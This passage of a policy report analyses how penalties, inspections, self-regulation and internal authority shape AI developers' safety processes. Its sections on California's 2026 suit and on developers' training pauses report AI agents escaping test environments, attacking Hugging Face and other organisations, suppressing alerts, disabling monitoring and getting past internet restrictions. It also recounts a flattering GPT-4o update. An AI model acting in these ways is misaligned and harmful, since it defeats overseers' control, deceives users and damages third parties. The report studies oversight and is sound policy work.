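The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can face the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

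In the European Union, *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

The table compares these penalties with the $20 million cost of reading the transcripts. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the second row shows the penalty if a court counts each week without a reader as a separate violation.

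| Rule | Largest penalty | Chance of detection needed if the penalty is the maximum | Chance needed if it is a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough | Even certain detection is not enough |
| California, 52 violations | $52 million | 38% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU | $600 million | 3.3% | 33% |

The European fine could plausibly be large enough to make an honest process worth its cost. The Californian fine could be large enough only if a court counted many violations and detection was likely. Even the original $10 million cap would have been too low if the court counted only one violation.

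These sums leave out the customers, investors and staff a company might lose if its negligence became public. A frontier developer probably worries about those losses more than about $1 million. The sums also leave out the sales lost when an effective process delays a product, as it sometimes will, which gives the company more reason to skip the process. If reading the transcripts also led to a delay that cost the company $200 million in sales, the chance of detection would have to rise from 3.3% to 37% for the maximum European fine to be enough to deter the company from skipping the reading.

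The European rule also affects p. The Commission can impose the same fine on a company that gives it incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model it wants to evaluate. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could face a smaller fine for withholding information than for the infringement the information would reveal. However, the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can also reduce or cancel the fine, so few companies will expect to pay the full 3% for a first offence.

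### Promises without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a test of what happens when L is close to zero. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster, and required every member to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required members to work towards reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much.

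Members graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

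King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Their emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, which Bennear later used to study state planning laws. They gave a chemical more weight if the government requires companies to report even small spills of it, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

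Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which compare each firm only with itself over time and so remove lasting differences between firms. This method can detect an effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

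Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by almost half. Firms outside the programme accounted for the change in pace after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from public pressure, which then fell on non-members, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If all members follow the same code and nobody can see who takes it seriously, a careless company gets the same credit as a careful one.

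There are innocent explanations too. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only emissions, and members may have improved in other ways. A later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 3 per 100 plants a year, a fall of more than two-thirds.

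The two findings are consistent if C differs by kind of harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, so the company gains a lot from preventing one and may follow good advice without being forced. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. AI developers have a similar mix of incentives. A company has strong reason to stop thieves from stealing its models, but much less reason to pay to prevent its agents from damaging other people's computers.

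King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the one that American nuclear power companies run through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one of these cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute had a better record than the chemical programme, but the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain this, because the nuclear industry was also smaller and its companies competed less. From this comparison, they suggest that industry programmes may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", because a trade association is reluctant to punish its own members and antitrust law limits its power to do so.

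The chemical industry did tighten its programme. Its representative responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check them. He also cited a federal report that credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

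No court can enforce the voluntary White House accord, a weakness it shares with the original chemical programme. The accord does at least call for an external auditor, but the companies decide what happens if the auditor finds a problem.

### Watching firms and threatening them

Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor penalties, so it can't show which matters more. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, come closer to separating the two. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and companies that use this scheme promise to police themselves. Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of these companies kept their promise.

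Plants were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a firm's willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

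Surveillance helps and threats don't, although both should frighten a firm. Perhaps a company that promises to police itself only because it has received a threatening letter mainly wants to end the threat. Regulators also don't send threats at random, so the threatened plants may have been less willing to police themselves to begin with. Either way, the finding on past records suggests that a mandated safety process is unlikely to reform the worst firms, because they are the most likely to treat it as paperwork.

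A natural experiment in California gives stronger evidence that inspections themselves work. The state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

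A Californian inspector who finds an unguarded saw can fine the employer and order it to fix the hazard, and the employer also pays for injuries through its insurance. In Gujarat, by contrast, extra random inspections barely improved compliance, probably because most plants had little to fear from another visit.

This is encouraging for inspection in general, but less so for inspection of safety plans, because an inspector can spot an unguarded saw more easily than an AI developer's neglected review of transcripts. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from fear of a fine and how much from inspectors pointing out dangers that employers had missed. If it was mostly the second, the regulator's expertise matters more than the size of its penalties.

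### The case against harsh punishment

Large penalties can make p smaller. Bardach and Kagan (1982) warned in *Going by the Book*, a study of American regulatory inspectors, that strict and punitive enforcement makes firms defensive. Managers who expect a fine for every fault stop telling inspectors about problems. They do the minimum the rule requires and hire lawyers to contest the rest. Engineers who used to ask inspectors for advice worry that their questions will be used as evidence.

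Penalising every fault a firm finds is particularly harmful under management-based regulation, which relies on firms to look for their own faults. A developer that searches hard for misbehaviour in its training runs creates a written record of it. If every entry may bring a penalty, the easiest way to avoid penalties is to search less. Firms that meant to comply may also become resentful and do only what the law can force them to do.

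Regulators still have reason to use penalties. A purely friendly regulator gives a dishonest firm no incentive to change, and honest firms will feel foolish if they spend $20 million on a process that a competitor gets away with faking.

Ayres and Braithwaite offered a way out of this dilemma in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They propose that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if the firm doesn't cooperate. The regulator first issues a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end near the bottom. They think persuasion works better when everybody knows that the regulator can close the firm, even if it hardly ever does.

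Short and Toffel's results fit this fairly well, since they favour close supervision with the threat of sanctions in the background. The American meat standard lost its most severe sanction in the Supreme Beef ruling, after which a plant could keep failing its Salmonella tests without having to close.

The ladder has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The regulator must distinguish firms that cooperate from firms that only seem to, and the difficulty of doing this is also what makes cosmetic compliance possible. The ladder also assumes that the regulator will get several chances, which is reasonable when a factory dumps a little too much waste each month. But if the first serious failure of an AI model is a catastrophe, a regulator that begins with advice may be too late.

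California and the EU have built quite different ladders:

| Step | California, under SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No formal procedure | The Commission can open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments |
| Demanding information or access | Required documents and incident reports only | Documents and access to models, with fines for refusal |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
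| Orders about the model | None | The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Stopping a training run | No power | No explicit power |

California lacks most of the steps in a graduated system of enforcement. Its attorney general can negotiate informally or issue a subpoena under other laws, but SB 53 provides only for a modest fine at the end of a lawsuit. The EU has a more complete range of enforcement measures, though the strongest ones concern models on the market.

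### Making a firm reform

A regulator that wants to do more than fine a firm, but not close it, can make the firm change how it works and have an outsider check that it does. Cristie Ford, a law professor, examined this option in *Toward a New Model for Securities Law Enforcement* (2005), after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The SEC, the American securities regulator, had responded to the scandals with record fines on companies, hoping to change corporate culture. Ford argues that fines were a poor tool for this. A fine may deter a company from openly breaking the law, but its effect on how people inside the company behave is very hard to predict.

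The SEC also offered lighter treatment to companies that had a compliance programme or cooperated after getting caught. Ford shares Krawiec's worry that this rewards programmes that exist mainly on paper. Enron had excellent rules on conflicts of interest, but its board waived them so that the finance chief could do business with the company on his own account. Cooperation can be just as misleading, because the worst companies may cooperate by handing over a few employees to take the blame.

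Ford prefers a type of settlement that the SEC had begun to use, in which the company hires an independent monitor to oversee its reforms for a set period. Unlike a fine, such a settlement gives someone a year or two inside the company to look for the causes of a failure. Because the company pays the monitor, as the polluters in Gujarat paid their auditors, Ford wants monitors to answer for their methods and results, and wants the SEC to gather enough information to judge whether the reforms worked.

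A settlement with an AI developer could follow this pattern. Suppose investigators find that a company's monitoring system had been off for six weeks. A fine alone wouldn't require the company to show that the system now works. A monitor appointed under the settlement could require this, perhaps with planted test cases, and could report to the state if the system still missed what it should catch.

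### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 carries a penalty that looks adequate but does very little. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation. A year of violations could therefore cost an employer roughly half a million dollars, which is probably much more than an audit costs.

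*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. An employer that finds no audit report on its competitors' websites can also easily persuade itself that it doesn't need one.

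New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025, reports that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors tested the city's telephone helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

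Relying on complaints was unlikely to work in hiring, because rejected candidates usually don't know that software was involved, and the employer failed to give them the notice that would have told them. The problem is worse in AI training, because people outside the company may never learn which checks it skipped.

The city's failure is also more basic than the one this report mainly addresses. Its officials overlooked missing documents, which are the easiest violations to detect. They would have had far more trouble discovering that an audit had tested the wrong data. With the probability of detection, p, close to zero, it hardly matters whether the fine is $1,500 or $15,000 a day.

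### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI, which began on 16 November 2026, tests whether a state can impose heavier consequences on a frontier developer. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment.

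Several allegations describe a safety process that OpenAI had on paper but did not follow. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says this was untrue and that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

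Both legal claims rest on older, general laws. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance law, which people usually use against conduct that harms a whole community, such as pollution. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

The choice of these laws makes sense given the limits of SB 53. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack wasn't a reportable incident under SB 53. The law also doesn't let the attorney general ask a court to order changes to how a developer trains or tests its models. Under the older laws, the state is asking for such an order, and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

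The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for the company. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. A court order would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than either penalty.

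OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incident, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

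The case also tests Bardach and Kagan's warning, because some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites a report in which OpenAI said its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed this, and some may advise their clients to investigate or publish less.

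Yet the state also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, a gentler approach had not made the company candid either. A sensible rule would penalize concealment much more heavily than an honestly reported failure. It would also bar the state from fining a company solely on the basis of its own prompt report, but let the state act on the danger the report reveals.

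### Pauses that developers imposed on themselves

The companies imposed a more expensive consequence on themselves while the state was still investigating. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

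In September an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during a training run. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

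These pauses show that a frontier developer will sometimes stop training for safety reasons, but they were short or partial and came after incidents. In each case the company decided how much to stop and when to start again. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August because its safeguards were ready or because two more weeks would have cost too much.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

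A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make the world less safe. But several companies are usually close to the front, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead will rarely apply. Whether it applies also depends on the company's own judgement of its lead.

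Legal enforcement could not have preserved the old promise, because SB 53 lets developers amend their frameworks. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and broken it, the penalty would have been at most $1 million per violation, much less than the cost of a long pause.

### Is stopping a training run what matters most?

A frontier developer probably values time most, so a compulsory stop would hurt it more than most fines. If each day of delay costs a company $10 million in idle chips and lost sales, a 60-day stop would cost as much as the maximum European fine in the earlier example. The company can also end a stop sooner by fixing the problem, whereas it has to pay a fine however quickly it acts.

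A stop also prevents harm directly. A fine prevents harm only if the company considers it beforehand, and the company can't pay more than it owns. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people could cause damage far beyond that amount, and a fine imposed afterwards would do little good.

Stopping the training run is sometimes the wrong remedy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so halting training alone would not have stopped them. OpenAI's September pause made more sense in this respect because it also covered evaluation and internal use. If the danger is that someone could steal the model, the company has to secure its computers, because pausing training leaves the finished model just as exposed.

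A penalty this severe also gives a company more reason to hide problems. An engineer who reports a suspicious transcript may stop a project worth billions, and colleagues will know who reported it. Officials may also hesitate to impose the penalty. If they must choose between sending a warning letter and suspending a national champion's biggest project, they will usually send the letter.

Days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and asked for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026), a report on a Russian marketing news site. A general halt, whatever its merits, would give developers little incentive to run a good safety process, because it would stop careful and careless developers alike.

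A narrower power would be more useful. If a developer's monitoring failed in one kind of training environment, the regulator could suspend work in environments of that kind until an outside evaluator had confirmed the repair. The regulator could extend the suspension to the whole training run if the developer concealed the failure or restarted without permission. Because the initial suspension would be limited, officials would be more likely to order it, and engineers would be less afraid to report monitoring failures.

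Even this would do little without detection. If there is a 2% chance that anyone discovers an empty process, a $600 million loss becomes an expected loss of only $12 million, which is less than the $20 million the process costs. Raising the chance to 10% would bring the expected loss to $60 million without increasing the penalty. The company's own staff are usually the first who could discover that nobody is reading the transcripts.

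## Authority and commitment inside the firm

An engineer who finds that nobody is reading the transcripts can tell her manager, tell the state or keep quiet. Her choice depends partly on what happened to the last person who raised a problem, and on whether anyone she can reach has the power to stop the work. Audits, inspections and fines change a firm's conduct only through people like her and her manager. A legally required safety process can therefore fail even if the law is sound and head office wants to obey it.

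### Thirteen mines

For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Gunningham and Sinclair interviewed 151 people, from general managers to crew members, at 13 Australian mines, and 12 more at head office. The mines belonged to two companies, given the names Minerals Inc and Coal Company in the paper. About seven years earlier, Minerals Inc had given all its mines the same safety standards, audits and reporting database. Its overall safety record had improved, but when the researchers combined five years of injury figures and audit scores for five of its mines, the worst did about twice as badly as the best.

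Coal Company had until recently let each of its eight mines manage safety in its own way, and the spread among them was very similar to that at the company with a uniform system. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the uniform system apparently did little to make the mines more alike.

At one Coal Company mine, workers had to fill in a card analysing the dangers before every shift and every new job. Miners readily admitted that it was common to take a week's worth of cards home and complete them in advance, so an auditor who counted the cards would have found none missing. Many said managers had given them neither the training nor the time to fill in the cards properly, and got angry if they stopped work to try.

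Workers at the low-ranking mines mostly distrusted their managers. Some didn't report incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something", and some thought the procedures existed mainly to protect management. If distrustful workers report fewer incidents, the worst mines may have been even worse than their recorded figures. Every mine shared the industry's history of strikes and fatal accidents, so this history alone can't explain why the mines differed. The distrust often went back to a local event, such as an abandoned attempt to cut jobs, that miners still talked about years later.

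The deputies, the lowest rank of manager, were in the hardest position. Underground crews on the night shift rarely see anyone more senior, so the safety system depends on the deputy. But deputies come from the crews and work beside them, and many weren't sure whether they belonged with management or the crew. Supervisors had humiliated several deputies for making safety decisions that hurt production. One of these deputies still had formal authority over safety but had learned not to use it, and he told the researchers that he wouldn't let the same thing happen again.

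Managers could also distrust those above them. Mine managers at Coal Company doubted that head office was competent to run the new standards, and one corporate leader admitted that he quickly lost interest when reading safety system charts.

The best mines had managers who answered complaints promptly, even if the answer was no, and who supported their deputies. One manager had shut his mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem, and his workers spoke highly of him for it. At another mine, managers involved an influential group of miners in a programme of safety observations from the start, so workers took it up, although miners elsewhere resented it.

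Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that formal systems work well only with trust and commitment at the site. They also warn that the tools head office favours, such as surveillance, performance tracking and audits, can increase distrust and so produce more of the ritual compliance they are meant to prevent. This complicates the case for more outside checks on AI developers. It is also the least certain part of the study, which rests on interviews and can't fully separate cause from effect, since a dangerous mine gives its workers good reason to distrust the managers. Still, distrust can do harm. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, Gunningham and Sinclair cite the investigation into the 2006 collapse at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania, which reported that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident.

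### Making someone responsible

Diversity programmes offer a larger test of which internal structures change a firm's behaviour. The study of American workplaces by Kalev and colleagues, which linked progress on diversity to having somebody responsible for it, compared seven programmes. It took its outcome data from reports that employers must send the federal government every year, and used a statistical model to compare each workplace before and after it adopted a programme. The table shows the estimated change in each group's share of management jobs.

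| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +14% | +30% | +10% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +9% | +14% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan, usually with an officer in charge | +8% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking groups | +7% | No clear change | −10% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +5% | No clear change | −8% |
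| Diversity training | No clear change | −6% | No clear change |

The first three programmes, which make a particular person or group responsible for progress, had the most consistent results. The gains were small in absolute terms: a 30% rise for Black women took their share of managers from 1.4% to 1.8%. But employers were more likely to have diversity training, which 39% of the workplaces had by 2002, than a committee (fewer than 20%) or full-time diversity staff (11%).

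Kalev and colleagues give an old explanation from sociology. If a goal is everyone's job, managers with production targets will put it off, and nobody will notice. A committee or an officer assigned to the goal checks on progress and, if it has stopped, asks why.

Federal contractors must appoint an officer of this kind, with "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Training worked better at contractors than elsewhere, probably because someone there had to follow it up. Government compliance reviews and discrimination lawsuits improved an employer's numbers, but winning a federal contract did not by itself. So both the internal officer and outside pressure seem to matter.

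Employers chose their own programmes, so those that set up committees may have been keener to change than others. To test for this, the researchers looked only at employers that adopted a given programme at some point, and checked whether the numbers had already begun to move two or three years before adoption. The results barely changed.

This general lesson probably carries over to safety, since safety also competes with production and firms can also satisfy the law with training sessions. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because a diversity committee can count managers once a year to see whether it is succeeding, while a safety committee at an AI developer cannot count the catastrophes it has prevented. Promoting a different candidate also rarely costs a firm much, while a safety officer may have to delay a product worth billions.

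The deputies at the mines show how little a named person can do without support. A powerless officer may make things worse by giving the firm someone to blame. In *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, Laufer (1999) argues that some firms buy just enough compliance to shift liability away from themselves, and that the blame then falls on "wayward" subordinates. An AI developer could similarly shift blame to a head of safety who signs every release without the power to block any of them.

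### How staff see the regulator

Staff are also less likely to tell an inspector about a problem if they see inspectors as the enemy. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, found that people in the same organization saw the regulator quite differently, depending on their expertise, their freedom to run their own work and how often they met an inspector. Gray worked on the production line of a Canadian steel plant for five months, and Silbey's team spent six years in American university laboratories. The study also drew on interviews with 158 truck drivers.

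People with little power mostly saw outside scrutiny as a threat. On a day when outsiders toured the plant, Gray found the floor clean, the guards on the machines and everyone in protective equipment. The next day the oil spills were back and the guards were off. One worker said he had signed a form stating he was trained, although he wasn't, because he didn't want to be the reason 450 people lost their jobs. In the laboratories, some workers cleaned up so frantically before inspections that they poured incompatible chemicals together and caused small explosions.

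Experts who ran their own work and rarely met an inspector tended to see safety rules as an obstacle. One chemist argued that the rules were irrelevant because his group was making substances whose hazards nobody knew yet. Professors left the safety paperwork to their students and avoided calling the safety staff until there was an accident.

The regulator became an ally only to staff who had some expertise and autonomy and met its officials often. One university's safety managers regularly asked Environmental Protection Agency lawyers for advice and swapped stories with them about difficult professors. The university's own lawyer, who rarely spoke to the agency outside formal meetings, treated it as an enemy throughout.

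Gray and Silbey offer these patterns as hypotheses and did not measure whether people who saw the regulator as an ally complied more. If the patterns hold at AI developers, senior researchers will resemble the chemists. They know more than any official about systems whose hazards are partly unknown, and they seldom meet officials. Contract workers who rate a model's answers will be more like the factory hands. A regulator that deals only with a company's lawyers and policy staff will therefore hear little from the people who know most about a training run. OpenAI's outside evaluators face a similar limit, because the company restricts which employees they may talk to.

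Frequent contact between inspectors and firms also carries a risk, because a friendly inspector may stop finding fault. In New South Wales, a mining disaster led inspectors to abandon advice and persuasion for a much tougher approach. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the role of trust*, found that advice and persuasion could lead to capture but that the tougher approach could be just as counterproductive.

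### What an outsider can look for

Nobody can inspect trust directly, but trust and authority affect things that leave a record. An inspector at an AI developer could ask these questions:

| Question | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run or a release without asking permission? | Names, ranks and the written rule | Only the chief executive, or a committee that the head of product chairs |
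| How often have they done it? | Dates, reasons and who lifted the stop | No stops in a year with many serious alarms |
| What happened to them afterwards? | Promotions, transfers and departures | People who stop work tend to leave |
| Did the safety budget survive? | Staff and computing power promised and delivered | Cuts in the weeks before a launch |
| Which date moved when testing ran late? | Successive versions of the launch plan | The launch date held and the testing got shorter |
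| Are the checks real? | Time stamps on reviews | One person approved 400 transcripts in ten minutes |

The number of stops is easy to misread, because a company that knows an inspector is counting them can stage a few that cause little disruption. The outcomes of internal disagreements are more informative. If the head of safety wanted three more weeks of testing and the head of product wanted none, the launch date shows who had more power.

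### Safety staff at AI developers

The public record on AI developers is patchy, and much of it concerns OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

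Safety testing at OpenAI also came under deadline pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had about a week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch that May, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The clearest case of a company overruling its testers comes from OpenAI's own account. Before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that releasing it was the wrong call and that it would treat such problems in future as grounds for blocking a release. The testers had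 expertise and a channel for reporting, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than user satisfaction.

A firm can also bypass its staff. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. A former OpenAI employee told the New York Times about this, and Microsoft first denied the account, then confirmed it.

Developers have also delayed model releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a publicly downloadable model, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it about three weeks later. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back for months. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety staff could have insisted on these delays, or on the training pauses of 2026, if the chief executive had disagreed. The public probably hears about overruled objections more often than successful ones, because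 staff who lose an argument may resign and talk to reporters.

### Boards

A board committee can give safety staff someone to appeal to above the chief executive. The voluntary White House accord calls for each signatory to have one. OpenAI's committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved this power, so the company can't quietly drop it.

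Formal power may still not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Halting one release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so a committee might find it easier to carry through.

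Directors also need to know what the company is doing. Helen Toner, a member of that board, later said she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A committee that hears only from the chief executive is unlikely to find out if nobody is reading the transcripts.

### Protection for people who report problems

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers now may not stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. They also may not punish those employees for reporting. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing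 evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. This partly addresses the problem Toner described. The monthly update is also a good idea, because miners were much more willing to accept a refusal from a manager who had looked into their complaint.

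The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out contractors and the data engineer who happens to notice the unread transcripts. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. A vague framework also weakens this protection, because an employee will struggle to show that the company broke it.

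Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. New York's also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it protects former employees and contractors. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances protects people who go to the press.

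None of these laws can do much about subtle retaliation. At a meeting in the steel plant that Gray and Silbey studied, a former team leader said that a summer student who complained about safety would get a worse job and might not be hired back the next year. The instructor running the meeting dismissed this as whining. A researcher whose next project received less computing power after they raised a safety concern would also struggle to prove why.

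### Can a law change a culture?

A sceptic could take the mines as proof that regulation doesn't matter. Minerals Inc had money, expertise and a committed head office, and it still couldn't get people at its worst mines to care about safety. A government is further away and knows less, so it has even less chance of doing so. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", and a company can meet most of that requirement by putting up posters and running an annual survey.

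This is right about attitudes, but much of what went wrong at the mines concerned authority. The deputy who had stopped work needed his supervisor to back him, whatever the supervisor privately thought about safety. A law can require a company to name someone who may stop a training run, give them direct access to the board, and prevent the product team from controlling their pay and promotion. The same Code similarly expects signatories to put central monitoring of risk under a senior manager who isn't also in charge of research or product development.

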